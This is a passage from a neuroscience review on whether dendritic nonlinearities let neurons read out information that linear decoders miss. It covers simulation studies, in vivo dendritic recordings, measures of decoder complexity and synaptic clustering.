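The seven-layer network was convolutional in time, so it applied the same filters at every moment. To compare the layer 5 cell with and without NMDA currents, Beniaguev, Segev and London trained 137 networks of different sizes and counted any with an AUC above 0.9910 as a good approximation. Only networks with five to eight layers met this threshold for the cell with NMDA currents, while one hidden layer was enough for the cell without them.

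NMDA currents also changed which inputs mattered. Without them, the network gave almost no weight to synapses on the apical tuft, even though the cell's dendrites could still produce occasional calcium spikes. When the cell had NMDA currents, some of the network's units responded mainly to those synapses. The researchers raised the input rates to the cell without NMDA currents to keep its average firing rate the same, so a simple loss of excitation doesn't explain the difference.

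Placing synapses on only part of the dendritic tree made the cell easier to imitate, which suggests that the shape of the dendrites also contributes. A single hidden unit was enough to fit the integrate-and-fire cell but not the cell without NMDA currents, so even that cell was not a point neuron by this test.

Seven layers is nevertheless a poor measure of how complicated the cell is. The researchers call it an upper bound, since they tried only two kinds of network and a smaller one might exist that their training did not find. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023) supports this. Its model matches the spikes of a detailed simulation of a layer 5 cell with a few thousand adjustable parameters, compared with millions for the convolutional network. The smaller model keeps a slowly fading memory of its past input. A convolutional network has no such memory and has to recompute the effect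 of slow NMDA currents from the recent spikes at each moment, which may be partly why it needs so many layers. The smaller model still transforms its inputs nonlinearly before the output, so it isn't a weighted sum either.

### How both results can be right

Ujfalussy and colleagues removed the mechanism that makes the soma fire and predicted the resulting voltage, whereas Beniaguev, Segev and London predicted when the cell fired. A small voltage error can matter a great deal when predicting spikes, because a difference of a millivolt near threshold can determine whether or when a spike occurs.

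The two groups also judged success differently. One measured how much a complex formula improved on a simple one, and found a gain of at most two percentage points. The other looked for networks that reached a fixed, very high threshold of 0.9910. A weighted sum would have failed that test whether it fell just short or did no better than chance, so we can't infer from the need for five layers how badly a weighted sum would do.

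An AUC of 0.9911 is less strict than it looks. A cell that fires once a second has 999 silent milliseconds for each one with a spike, and at that AUC about nine of the silent ones score higher than the one with the spike, on average. The share of voltage variance explained is also an imperfect measure. By that measure, the fit to the integrate-and-fire neuron was the worst of the three, although that neuron only adds its inputs and its spikes were the easiest to predict.

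The cells also differ, since the layer 5 cell is larger and can fire long calcium spikes in its apical dendrite. The effect of the difference in input is harder to judge. The layer 2/3 cell received clustered input calibrated to recordings, while the layer 5 cell received random input over its whole tree. Clustering should make dendritic events more likely, so it can't easily explain why the layer 2/3 cell looked more linear. But random input with changing rates may have driven the layer 5 cell through a wider range of states than it goes through in a living animal.

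In *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree*, Kim, Ujfalussy and Lengyel (2023) simulated a CA1 pyramidal cell with 2,000 excitatory and 200 inhibitory inputs in an animal running around a track. A two-layer formula explained 96% of the variance of the cell's somatic voltage, about as much as deeper formulas did. But its errors were largest at high voltages, near the firing threshold, where it missed the small bumps left by dendritic sodium spikes. These bumps strongly influenced when the cell fired, since the timing of output spikes was much easier to predict from the voltage with the bumps than without them.

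The researchers then split the somatic voltage into the part that depended on dendritic sodium channels and the rest. A single unit predicted the rest almost as well as several did. The sodium-dependent part required several units, each with its own cluster of synapses and internal dynamics that let it respond briefly and then stop, as a spike does. Even these units explained only some of the variance in the sodium-dependent part. In this model, one neuron therefore has an almost linear response that accounts for most of its voltage and a branch-specific response that sets the timing of many of its spikes.

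Kim and colleagues also found that the AUC could not detect the difference that the bumps made, because moments without spikes dominate it. A measure that gives more weight to spikes did detect it. A model can therefore score high on either of the usual measures and still miss part of what the dendrites do.

If the next neurons respond to how many spikes arrive within tens of milliseconds, the linear part may capture most of what matters for readout. Ujfalussy and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that a linear sum of input spike counts accounts for about 80% of the variance in a neuron's average firing rate. The local events become much more important if the next neurons depend on exact spike timing.

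### Dendrites in living animals

All of these results come from simulations. Recordings from living animals are much harder to compare with a weighted sum because the inputs are mostly unknown. The recordings that Ujfalussy and colleagues used to calibrate their model were also evidence for dendritic computation. In *Dendritic spikes enhance stimulus selectivity in cortical neurons in vivo*, Smith, Smith and colleagues (2013) recorded from dendrites in the visual cortex of lightly anaesthetised and awake mice while they watched moving stripes. The stripes triggered spikes that began in the dendrites. Goetz, Groen and colleagues (2015) note in *Synaptic input patterns triggering local dendritic spikes in vivo* that these spikes came at high frequencies only when the stripes had the neuron's preferred orientation. When Smith's group suppressed the dendritic spikes, by lowering the cell's voltage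 or blocking its NMDA receptors from inside, the soma's voltage became less selective for orientation.

A point neuron could produce the same selectivity with larger weights on inputs that prefer the right orientation and an output curve that steepens as the weighted total grows. If the total is 10 for the preferred orientation and 6 for another, squaring both raises the ratio between them from about 1.7 to about 2.8. Blocking NMDA receptors could flatten such a curve and reduce selectivity. So the experiment shows that dendritic spikes help produce the neuron's tuning, but not that the tuning requires separate computations in separate branches. A weighted sum without a curve would not explain why blocking the spikes reduced selectivity, unless the block weakened some inputs more than others.

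Smith's group recorded from one dendrite at a time, so they could not see how far each event spread. Francioni, Padamsey and Rochefort (2019), in *High and asymmetric somato-dendritic coupling of V1 layer 5 neurons*, imaged calcium in several branches of the same neuron in awake mice that were free to run. In 70 tuft branches from 14 neurons, fewer than 3% of calcium events appeared in only one of a neuron's imaged branches, and most of these local events were barely large enough to detect. Events in the tuft nearly always also appeared in the soma, but about 40% of somatic events faded before they reached the far tuft. Running and visual stimulation made the neurons more active without changing this coupling.

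Much of this would also be true of a neuron that only added its inputs. Once the soma fires, its spike travels back into the dendrites and produces calcium signals there. Smaller events fade along the way, which fits this explanation. A large tuft event that then makes the soma fire would go beyond a weighted sum, but it could still act as one nonlinearity for the whole cell. The recordings are therefore evidence against frequent large events confined to single branches. They don't test whether weaker inputs add linearly, because calcium imaging misses most small changes in voltage.

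The rarity of local events may also depend on how one counts them. Fogel and Ujfalussy (2026), in *Analysis of dendritic input currents during place field dynamics*, tracked the voltage in all 153 dendritic branches of a simulated CA1 cell. About 90% of distinct dendritic events were local, involving fewer than two branches on average. The other 10% were global events, somatic spikes that travelled back into the dendrites, and each reached about 60 times as many branches. If each event is counted once in every branch it reaches, 100 events give about 160 local counts and 1,080 global ones, so a recording from a single branch would show mostly global events. Global activity also dominated the variance, about 70% of which followed a single pattern shared across the whole tree. The difference in counting can't fully explain the gap between these results and the mouse recordings, which measured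 calcium in another kind of cell, but it makes the two sets of figures less contradictory than they seem.

In other recordings, tuft dendrites have a larger and more specific role. *NMDA spikes enhance action potential generation during sensory input* (2014) reports that NMDA spikes in the tufts of layer 2/3 neurons strongly affected how many spikes the cells fired. These NMDA spikes typically occurred in several branches at once, which again fits a nonlinearity shared by much of the tree. But Gable, Newman and colleagues (2026), in *Tuft Dendrite Spikes Are Accompanied by Selective Input From Distinct Functional Networks*, imaged both glutamate input and calcium in layer 5 tufts while mice performed a licking task. When a dendrite spiked, the accompanying rise in synaptic input was highly specific to that dendrite. If different branches receive input from different groups of neurons, they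 have the arrangement that the two-layer model requires, but it remains to be shown that the soma combines their responses as the model also requires.

The newest recordings, reported in *Highly attenuated dendritic propagation of isolated synaptic potentials in vivo* (Cornejo, Bouazza-Arostegui and colleagues, 2026), compare synaptic potentials directly with the voltage at the soma. They used a fluorescent voltage-sensitive protein to image spines on layer 2/3 neurons in anaesthetised mice, with an electrode on the soma. While the soma was at rest, 80.1% of spine events caused little or no detectable voltage change there. The voltage rose by an estimated 23 millivolts in the spine and 15 in the neighbouring dendrite, but by only about 0.6 at the soma. Stimulating the whiskers with puffs of air gave similar results, with 48% of somatic responses indistinguishable from noise.

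A weighted sum with small weights would produce almost the same result as a dendrite that ignores isolated inputs and responds only to groups. At 0.6 millivolts per input, about 33 inputs arriving together would depolarize the soma by 20 millivolts, a typical distance to threshold, and make the cell fire, even though each input would be hard to detect alone. Weights this small are hardly surprising in a layer 2/3 neuron, which receives around 8,000 excitatory inputs. When Cornejo and colleagues stimulated many axons at once with an electrode, the soma depolarized by about 13 millivolts, and they acknowledge that linear summation could explain their data.

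The somatic responses fit a simple model less well, because they were smaller than the 2.7 millivolts that a passive model of the dendrite predicted, and distance from the soma explained little about how much a signal shrank. A constant leak caused by background activity would only make the weights smaller. But if nearby inhibitory synapses reduced the signal, each input's effect would depend on which other synapses were active, as in the local vetoes that Koch, Poggio and Torre simulated. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations. Anaesthesia may also have altered inhibition, although a smaller test in awake mice also found that signals shrank strongly.

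### Adding spikes and adding firing rates

A nonlinear dendrite can even help a neuron compute a weighted sum. A linear decoder usually adds up firing rates, but a neuron never receives a rate. It receives spikes, and must in effect estimate from them how active its inputs are. Ujfalussy, Makara and colleagues (2015), in *Dendritic nonlinearities are tuned for efficient spike-based computations in cortical circuits*, worked out the best way to do this. If the neuron should compute a function f of its inputs' underlying activities u, and it receives the spikes s, the response with the smallest average squared error is

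g(s) = ∫ f(u) P(u | s) du

where P(u | s) is the probability of each possible set of activities given the spikes. Even if f is a plain weighted sum, g may not be, because correlated inputs carry information about one another.

Suppose three input neurons are active together 10% of the time and at rest otherwise. In a short window, each fires a spike with probability 0.5 when active and 0.1 at rest. The receiving neuron should report their average firing probability, which is a linear function of their activity. Bayes' rule gives the best estimates:

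| Spikes received | Probability that the inputs are active | Best estimate of their firing probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.11 |
| 1 | 15% | 0.16 |
| 2 | 61% | 0.34 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.47 |

The first spike raises the estimate by 0.05, the second by 0.18 and the third by 0.13. One spike could easily occur by chance, two make it likely that the group is active, and the third adds less because little doubt remains. This pattern is roughly the sigmoid that physiologists find on single branches, and here it helps carry out a linear computation. If the three inputs were independent, each spike would raise the estimate by the same amount.

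The theory also predicted how the dendrites of two types of cortical pyramidal cell should combine inputs in slices, based on firing statistics of the cells' inputs recorded in living animals. The predictions matched the dendrites' responses to glutamate uncaging, and the dendrites needed working NMDA receptors to come close to the best response.

A dendrite that sums spikes nonlinearly is not necessarily evidence against a linear readout of firing rates. The word decoder of Rajalingham and colleagues, for instance, took a weighted sum of averaged rates. A neuron that had to recover the same sum from one brief volley of correlated spikes might do it better with nonlinear dendrites than by adding up the spikes.

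## The proposal to grade decoders by complexity instead of linearity

How closely a neuron approximates a weighted sum depends on its type, its input and whether we ask about its voltage or its spike timing. A strict division between linear and nonlinear decoders fits this evidence poorly, and *Beyond linear regression* (Ivanova, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2022) proposes dropping the division. The paper discusses mapping models, which are fitted functions that relate brain activity to features of interest, such as the category of a picture. A decoder is a mapping model that predicts the features from the activity.

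Ivanova and colleagues argue that the right mapping model depends on what researchers want to find out. Someone who wants to predict from a brain scan whether mild cognitive impairment will turn into Alzheimer's disease can use any decoder that works on new patients. By contrast, researchers who want to know whether an early or a late layer of an artificial network better matches activity in IT need a mapping too weak to turn the early layer's features into the late layer's, and a linear one often serves well. (*Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) adapts a similar list of goals to artificial networks.) The argument that a linear decoder approximates what a downstream neuron can read concerns another goal, biological plausibility, and Ivanova and colleagues raise three objections to that argument.

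### Too strict and too permissive

Some decoders combine signals that no part of the brain receives together. For example, scalp electrodes and magnetic sensors around the head pick up activity from all over the brain, and only the experimenter reads out the combined pattern. This objection doesn't apply to the recordings of Hung and colleagues, which came from one visual area.

Real readout is also likely to be sparse and nonlinear. A sparse readout draws on a small share of an area's neurons, whereas a standard linear decoder gives some weight to every neuron or voxel in the recording. As evidence of nonlinearity, Ivanova and colleagues cite work including Beniaguev, Segev and London's simulated layer 5 cell and Gidon and colleagues' study of human dendrites. These two studies make it risky to assume that readout is linear, though neither establishes how nonlinear it is.

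The remaining objection is that linear decoders can exploit information that no neuron could use, for example when they decode orientation from V1 with MRI. *Local opposite orientation preferences in V1* explains how a coarse bias could make this work. V1 responds slightly more to radial orientations, those that point towards the centre of gaze. A grating tilted to the left is roughly radial in the upper left and lower right of the visual field, so it produces a stronger response in the parts of V1 that represent those quarters. A grating tilted to the right does the same for the other two quarters. A linear decoder can tell the gratings apart by comparing quarters, without access to the fine columns of neurons that prefer different orientations.

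Ivanova and colleagues' claim that some linearly decodable features "could not possibly be read out by a downstream neuron" is probably too strong for this example. Part of the bias comes from the edge of the stimulus, where a grating contains extra radial orientation. But Roth, Kay and Merriam (2022), in *Natural scene sampling reveals reliable coarse-scale orientation tuning in human V1*, found that the edge doesn't explain all of it. They used scans of eight people who each viewed 9,000 to 10,000 natural scenes, and fitted two models to each voxel, one that ignored orientation and one that gave each orientation its own weight. Both explained only about 3% of the variance on average. But in the voxels with the cleanest signals, including orientation improved the predictions, and the voxels' preferences formed a smooth, roughly radial map.

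The coarse bias therefore partly reflects how V1's neurons respond. A neuron with inputs from all four quarters of the map could in principle use this bias, and even the edge effect changes which V1 neurons fire. Such a neuron is implausible because it would need inputs from distant parts of V1 in both hemispheres. The example still illustrates that a decoder's success doesn't reveal which signal it used, as Ritchie and colleagues also argued.

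Ivanova and colleagues conclude that unconstrained linear decoders may be both "overly limiting", because they can miss what a nonlinear neuron could extract, and "overly greedy", because they can use signals that no neuron receives. Requiring sparse weights makes a decoder less greedy, but this works poorly for MRI because a single voxel already combines signals from many neurons.

### Three ways to measure complexity

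Ivanova and colleagues suggest asking how complex a mapping is, not just whether it is linear, and they describe three common measures of complexity. If two sets of features predict brain activity equally well, the set with the simpler mapping may be the better account. For readout, they would consider a range of decoders and judge that the brain is more likely to use a feature downstream if a simpler decoder can decode it.

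**Number of parameters.** This is the easiest to compute. Akaike's information criterion, for instance, scores a model as

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

where k is the number of fitted parameters, L is the probability that the fitted model assigns to the data, and lower scores are better. An extra parameter must raise ln L by more than 1 to improve the score.

The number of parameters can be a poor guide to a model's flexibility. A standard measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) gives the example of the curves sin(αx), which have a single parameter but an infinite VC dimension. For linear decoders, the parameter count can instead overstate flexibility. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains that a linear decoder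 of d inputs normally has a VC dimension of d. But if every pattern lies within a distance D of the origin and the decoder must leave a margin γ around its boundary, the dimension is about D²/γ². With D = 10 and γ = 2, that is 25, even for a decoder with 1,000 weights.

**Minimum description length.** This is the number of bits needed to specify a decoder in some agreed code. Suppose we record 1,000 neurons and store each weight in 8 bits. One linear decoder uses 100 neurons that we picked in advance. Another considers all 1,000, but a sparsity penalty sets all but five of its weights to zero:

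| Decoder | Fitted parameters | Description length |
|---|---|---|
| 100 neurons, all with non-zero weights | 101 | 808 bits |
| 1,000 neurons, five with non-zero weights | 1,001 | about 100 bits |

Specifying the sparse decoder takes 10 bits for the number of non-zero weights, 43 for their positions, and 48 for their values and the threshold. The decoder is simpler by description length but more complex by parameter count. Description length seems to be the better measure for readout here, because a neuron that uses five inputs needs less wiring than one that uses 100.

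But the ranking depends on the code. If the code lists every weight, including the zeros, the sparse decoder takes 8,008 bits and becomes the more complex one. Sterkenburg and colleagues stress that which models are simple always depends on the encoding. Ivanova and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness and say that researchers without a natural code for the decoders they are comparing may prefer another measure.

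Description length can nevertheless show differences that accuracy does not. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, trained decoders on the internal activity of ELMo, an early language model. One task was to name each word's part of speech. In a control task, every word had an arbitrary label that the decoder could only memorise. At the lowest layer, the decoder was more accurate on the arbitrary labels (96.3%) than on the parts of speech (93.7%). Voita and Titov also calculated how many bits it would take to send all the labels to someone who already had the activity. The sender and receiver train the same decoder on the labels sent so far, use it to compress the next batch, and then retrain it. The arbitrary labels took 302 kilobits and the parts of speech only 173, because the decoder learned the real regularity from fewer examples.

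**Sample complexity** is the number of training examples a decoder needs to reach a chosen level of performance. Researchers can estimate it by training on increasingly large sets and plotting performance against set size. For the data of Hung and colleagues, such a curve would show whether the nonlinear classifiers were still improving at 539 examples.

*Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) shows why we must set a level of performance before comparing representations by complexity. Suppose the task is to report whether the number of active bits in some hidden subset of d bits is odd or even. If the subset has two bits, this is XOR. One representation contains the correct label with 10% of its values flipped. A decoder can copy this noisy label and be right 90% of the time after almost no training, but it will never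 improve. Another representation contains the raw bits, from which a suitable algorithm can work out the hidden subset after d independent examples and then make no errors. The noisy label therefore looks better only until there are enough examples to find the subset. It has the lower sample complexity if we require 85% accuracy, but only the raw bits can reach 95%.

Whitney and colleagues also propose adding up a decoder's excess error over an endless stream of examples. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out that this requires effectively unlimited data and the best achievable error, which may be unknown. Neural recordings seldom supply that much data or reveal the best achievable error.

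Their example also shows why none of these measures directly captures what a neuron can read. The algorithm that learns from the raw bits solves equations in which 1 + 1 = 0. With 100 bits it needs only slightly more than 100 examples, yet no point neuron can compute the answer if the hidden subset has two or more bits. Description length has the same problem. If the code has a symbol for XOR, that symbol and 19 more bits specify the XOR of any two of the 1,000 neurons, far fewer bits than either linear decoder in the table needs. A point neuron can compute both linear decoders but not the XOR. Ivanova and colleagues' suggestion that simpler mappings are more likely to be in use downstream therefore works only if the measure assigns high complexity to operations that are hard for neurons.

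### What linearity still offers

Anyone can apply the linear standard without first choosing a code, a target accuracy or a learning algorithm. They still have to choose how to represent neural activity, because a decoder that is linear in firing rates is not linear in their logarithms. But physiology gives a reason to start from spikes, since a downstream neuron receives spikes.

Linear decoders also make studies easier to compare, though a shared method can bias them all in the same way. Schaeffer et al. (2024) argue in *Does Maximizing Neural Regression Scores Teach Us About the Brain?* that rankings of artificial networks by how well they linearly predict brain activity may reflect general properties of linear regression instead of how brain-like the networks are.

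A brain that relied on linear readout might not lose much. *Latent computing by biological neural networks* describes populations whose activity carries a small number of underlying variables. A linear readout may need K + 1 variables to extract the information that a nonlinear readout gets from K. In the example of the two circles, one extra neuron with activity x₁² + x₂² was enough. Linear formats can therefore require few extra variables, though this doesn't show that the brain always uses them. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) argues that linear codes are useful because they are easy to read, but that the brain is a deep network that can approximate codes of any complexity, so researchers have to discover the limits empirically rather than assume them.

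The most defensible version of the linear standard treats linear decodability as sufficient for availability but not necessary. On this view, downstream neurons can use any information that a linear decoder can extract, and they may also use information that it can't, because dendritic nonlinearities can let a neuron compute more than a weighted sum. The standard still needs to exclude linear solutions that a neuron couldn't implement, or it will count too much information as available.

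One obstacle is Dale's law, which *Learning in Deep Networks under Dale's Constraint* (2026) states as the rule that each neuron is either excitatory or inhibitory, so all its outgoing effects have the same sign. *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* describes how a linear decoder, which can ignore this rule, may give a large negative weight to a channel that carries no information about the stimulus, in order to cancel noise. Suppose neuron 1 carries s + n and neuron 2 carries only n, where the signal s is +1 or −1 and the noise n is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Subtracting neuron 2 from neuron 1 recovers s perfectly. If both neurons are excitatory and connect directly to the downstream neuron, it does best by ignoring neuron 2 and is right 84% of the time. If neuron 2 instead acts through an inhibitory cell that adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5,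 the downstream neuron can be right 98% of the time. In this example, nearly matching the linear decoder therefore takes a small circuit rather than a single neuron.

Researchers can build such limits into the decoder. *A Bayesian approach for inferring neuronal connectivity from calcium fluorescent imaging data* (2011) describes a method that estimates the connections between neurons, assuming sparse connections and Dale's law. A sparsity penalty can also sharply reduce the data required. If a decoder with realistic signs and a realistic number of inputs still succeeds on spikes from one area, the claim of sufficiency is fairly safe. An unconstrained linear decoder that succeeds on voxels or scalp recordings does not support that claim.

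### Decoders built to match a neuron

Another option is to start from the reader. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) provides a way to do this. Let V be the set of predictions that some reader can make. The usable information that activity X gives that reader about a variable Y is

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

where H_V(Y) is the reader's smallest average error, in bits, when it has no access to X, and H_V(Y | X) is its smallest average error when it has. If V contains every possible prediction, this is ordinary mutual information.

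Suppose two neurons are independently active half the time, and let Y be their XOR. The mutual information between the pair and Y is 1 bit. The usable information for a decoder limited to logistic regression is 0, because its best prediction is to give each answer a probability of one half. Adding a third neuron that fires when both of the others do raises the usable information to 1 bit and leaves the mutual information unchanged. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the same contrast for highly nonlinear codes. The standard view in neuroscience limits V, the set of allowed predictors, to linear ones, but we could instead choose the functions that a particular kind of neuron can compute.

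*Impact of dendritic non-linearities on the computational capabilities of neurons* (2024) uses a version of the two-layer neuron model that would suit this proposal. The model divides N inputs equally among K dendritic branches, allows only positive weights, and subtracts a threshold on each branch to represent inhibition. We could fit it to recorded activity just as we fit a linear decoder. With a single sigmoid branch, the model is a point neuron, so K is a biologically meaningful measure of a decoder's complexity.

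More realistic biology doesn't always make the reader more powerful. Safaai, Richards and colleagues (2026), in *When Branch-Local Shunting Helps*, study branches on which inhibition divides the effect of excitation. With excitation E and inhibition I, both measured relative to the membrane's leak, the voltage of a single branch is E/(1 + E + I). It exceeds a threshold τ between 0 and 1 exactly when

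E − ρI > ρ, where ρ = τ/(1 − τ)

This is a linear decoder, although the voltage is not a linear function of the inputs. Only a neuron that combines several such branches can go beyond linear decoding. Safaai and colleagues also fitted decoders of this kind to recordings from V1 in three mice. Division had its largest advantage over addition and subtraction when the decoder used few neurons, but it did worse than they did when the decoder used the most neurons and each neuron had strong noise of its own.

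### Why a limited reader leaves most things implicit

Allowing nonlinear decoders doesn't make all the information in the retina explicit if the decoder has a fixed number of branches and synapses. It would if the number of branches were unlimited, because a two-layer decoder could then approximate practically any function.

*Hardware-Amenable Structural Learning for Spike-based Pattern Classification* (2014) gives formulas for counting the ways to wire a neuron whose synapses all have the same strength. With 100 input lines and 400 synapses, a linear neuron can have about 4 × 10¹⁰⁶ wirings. If the synapses sit on 40 nonlinear branches with ten on each, the number rises to about 2 × 10⁴⁹⁷. With fixed thresholds, each wiring computes one function, so the branched neuron can compute only a minute fraction of the yes-or-no functions of 100 inputs, whose number has about 4 × 10²⁹ digits.

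Suppose a neuron should fire whenever both inputs in any one of several pairs are active, and the pairs share no inputs. If each input contacts only one branch, and no branch's response falls as its total input grows, a neuron with 40 branches can handle 40 pairs but not 41. Putting two pairs on one branch would recreate the problem of the red disc and the green square within that branch, and splitting pairs between branches fails for a similar reason. A linear decoder cannot handle even two pairs. With this neuron as the decoder, more information would therefore count as explicit than with a linear decoder, but the amount would still be limited.

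Object identity in the retina would almost certainly remain implicit. The human cells that Eyal and colleagues modelled had roughly 30,000 synapses, so one of them could sample at most about 3% of the retina's million ganglion cells. From that sample, it would have to compute with one layer of branches what the whole ventral stream computes.

### What we would need to know

*High-Fidelity Coding with Correlated Neurons* notes that too little is known about the architecture of readout circuits and the biophysics of readout neurons to constrain decoders. It treats one- and two-layer readouts as likely candidates because known properties of neurons could implement them.

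We would need to know how many branches the downstream neuron has. *Statistical physics of neural systems with non-additive dendritic coupling* (2015) cites estimates of around 50 to 100 independent sites per neuron that can produce dendritic spikes, depending on the type of neuron, but adds that an exact number is unlikely to exist if inputs interact within sliding windows. We would also need to know how many inputs the neuron takes from the area, which of them excite it, and whether its branches amplify strong input or saturate. The statistics of the input matter too, because Ujfalussy and colleagues found that correlations between inputs determine the best way for a dendrite to combine them.

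It is harder to decide where inputs should land on the dendrites. If the fitting procedure can assign any input to any branch, we are assuming that the neuron could learn the same arrangement. If we fix the arrangement at random, we may underestimate what a neuron can decode when learning has arranged its synapses. Running both versions would at least give a range of estimates. Varying K, the uncertain number of branches, between 1 and 100 would show whether a result depends on it.

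Researchers can use behaviour to test what the brain reads without knowing any of this. In *Revealing nonlinear neural decoding by analyzing choices*, Yang, Walker and colleagues (2021) consider a neuron that responds positively to an edge with one contrast and negatively when black and white are swapped. If both versions are equally common, the neuron's average response carries no information about the edge's orientation, but the square of its response does. A decoder that squares such responses before summing them could therefore recover the orientation, which a weighted sum of the raw responses would miss.

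If an animal uses a response pattern optimally, the pattern's correlation with the animal's choices, for a fixed stimulus, should be

C = d′ₖ / d′

where d′ₖ measures how well that pattern alone distinguishes the stimuli and d′ measures how well the animal does. The patterns can include squares and products of neural responses. Yang and colleagues applied this test to recordings from V1 in monkeys that judged which distribution an oriented stimulus came from, and the data were consistent with nearly optimal nonlinear decoding. This is evidence that the brain uses information in V1 that a linear decoder would miss. But the test covers everything between V1 and the monkey's choice, which could involve many neurons in several areas, so it can't set the limit for a single neuron.

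## What a neuron with active dendrites could read that a linear decoder misses

A neuron with active dendrites can compute functions that no weighted sum can. This changes what the neuron can read in practice only if the right inputs reach the right branches, and only if brain areas hold information in a form that a linear decoder misses.

### How many associations a neuron can store

Theorists often measure a neuron's power by giving it a list of random input patterns, each with a random instruction to fire or stay silent, and asking how long the list can get before the neuron can no longer follow every instruction. For P patterns there are 2ᴾ possible sets of instructions. Take a point neuron with N synapses, a threshold of zero and weights that may be positive or negative. Unless the patterns happen to line up in some special way, the number of sets it can follow is

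2 · Σ C(P − 1, k), with k running from 0 to N − 1

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. When P = 2N, this is exactly half of the 2ᴾ sets. In a large neuron the change is sudden. With 1,000 synapses, it can follow nearly every set of instructions for 1,800 patterns and almost none for 2,200, so its capacity is about two patterns per synapse.

If every weight must be positive, as for excitatory inputs, the capacity falls to one pattern per synapse (when half the inputs are active in each pattern and half the patterns should trigger a spike). Clarissa Lauditi and colleagues use this as their baseline in *Impact of dendritic non-linearities on the computational capabilities of neurons*. Their two-layer neuron also has only positive weights, but its branches follow a curve that is linear for weak input, then steep, then flat, which approximates the recordings of Polsky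 and colleagues.

With very little inhibition, the branch totals stay in the linear part of the curve, and the neuron stores no more than a point neuron. More inhibition spreads the totals over the whole curve and raises capacity. Branches whose responses level off gain much more than branches that stay silent below a threshold and respond linearly above it. The calculation assumes a very large number of branches and gives only an upper bound. For a neuron with 30 to 100 branches, Lauditi and colleagues put the limit at roughly six or seven patterns per synapse.

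They also trained a simulated neuron with 999 synapses on 27 branches. It learned more than one pattern per synapse without errors, which no point neuron with positive weights can do. It still learned fewer patterns than the calculated limit, especially when dendritic inhibition was strong. With about 500 patterns, few enough for both kinds of neuron to learn, the branched neuron needed fewer training steps and made fewer mistakes when the researchers flipped some of the inputs or added noise to the weights. It was also better than the point neuron at telling odd digits from even ones and birds from ships in new images.

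After training, the branched neuron also left up to 70% of its possible synapses at zero strength, compared with half for a point neuron with positive weights at capacity. In the rat cortex recordings that Lauditi and colleagues used for comparison, only about 12% of pyramidal cell pairs were connected, which is sparser than the model could get without an extra requirement that its responses be robust.

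These gains are smaller relative to a fitted linear decoder, which can use negative weights and so can store two patterns per synapse. A neuron with excitatory inputs has to more than double the capacity of its point-neuron equivalent to store more than the decoder.

### Why capacity is not access

A high capacity also doesn't mean that a neuron can read a variable from a brain area. Capacity is measured with random patterns and instructions, so the neuron only has to memorise a list. To read a variable, it must compute one particular function of the activity, even for patterns it has never received.

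Whether it can depends on which inputs share a branch. Let S be the total that the branches send to the soma, and write S(1, 0) for its value when input x₁ is active, x₂ is silent and all other inputs stay fixed. If x₁ and x₂ have no branch in common, then

S(1, 1) − S(1, 0) − S(0, 1) + S(0, 0) = 0

however nonlinear the branches are. The two inputs simply add, and the only nonlinearity left is the neuron's output threshold. If each input contacts one of 40 branches at random, a given pair shares a branch only 2.5% of the time. If each input contacts five different branches, the chance that a pair meets somewhere rises to 51%, though each meeting then involves only a fifth of each input's synapses.

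*Synaptic clustering emerges from learning and supports covariance discrimination* (Jones, Richards and colleagues, 2026) describes a task with four classes that differ only in how 200 inputs are grouped into 20 blocks of ten. Inputs in the same block are strongly correlated (0.9 before a final rescaling), while inputs in different blocks are only weakly correlated (0.3). Each input has the same average and spread in every class, so no input is informative by itself. A standard linear classifier was right about 35% of the time, where guessing gives 25%. A quadratic classifier, which can use products of inputs, was right every time.

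A branch can turn this kind of information into a difference in its average response. Suppose ten inputs with a variance of 1 converge on a branch. If they all belong to one block, the variance of their sum is 10 + 90 × 0.9 = 91. If they come from ten different blocks, it is 10 + 90 × 0.3 = 37. The average of the sum is the same in both cases, so a branch that only added its inputs would send the soma the same average signal. But if the inputs are normally distributed, a branch that responds only when the sum is at least 10 above its average would respond 15% of the time in the first case and 5% in the second. Several such branches could identify the class fairly well, provided that each one collects inputs from a single block.

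Jones and colleagues' model had four neurons, one for each class, each with a small dendritic tree and 140 excitatory and 140 inhibitory synapses. Training could change the synapses' strength and move them between branches. To do well, the model needed a dendritic response like that of NMDA receptors, inhibition that divides the effect of excitation, and the freedom to move synapses. Removing any one of these brought accuracy closer to chance. In the trained neurons, inputs from the same block tended to end up on the same outer branches.

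When the researchers then shuffled the trained neurons' excitatory connections, leaving the dendritic responses intact, accuracy fell to about that of the linear classifier. Shuffling the inhibitory connections reduced it to chance. This is good evidence that a nonlinear dendrite helps little without the right wiring. But as Jones and colleagues point out, the test doesn't isolate the effect of clustering, because shuffling also disrupts everything else the neuron has learned about its connections. They also don't claim that real neurons use backpropagation, the model's training method.

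### Do related synapses share a branch?

Most of the evidence comes from mapping where synapses are, because experimenters can't yet rewire a living dendrite to see what the neuron loses. They can block NMDA receptors, but this both prevents clusters from forming and removes the nonlinearity that would make clusters useful.

Some synapses are close enough together to interact. In *Clusters of synaptic inputs on dendrites of layer 5 pyramidal cells*, Gökçe, Bonhoeffer and Scheuss (2016) used light to activate layer 5 neurons in slices of mouse visual cortex and located their synapses on other layer 5 neurons. The synapses formed clusters of 4 to 14 within 30 micrometres of dendrite, which is within the range over which Polsky and colleagues found strong supralinear summation. The clusters are smaller than the 20 or so synapses that triggered an NMDA spike in Eyal and colleagues' models of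 human cells, but rodent dendrites differ, and inputs can reinforce one another without producing a full spike. The clusters would matter only if their synapses were active at about the same time, which can't be determined from a map of their locations.

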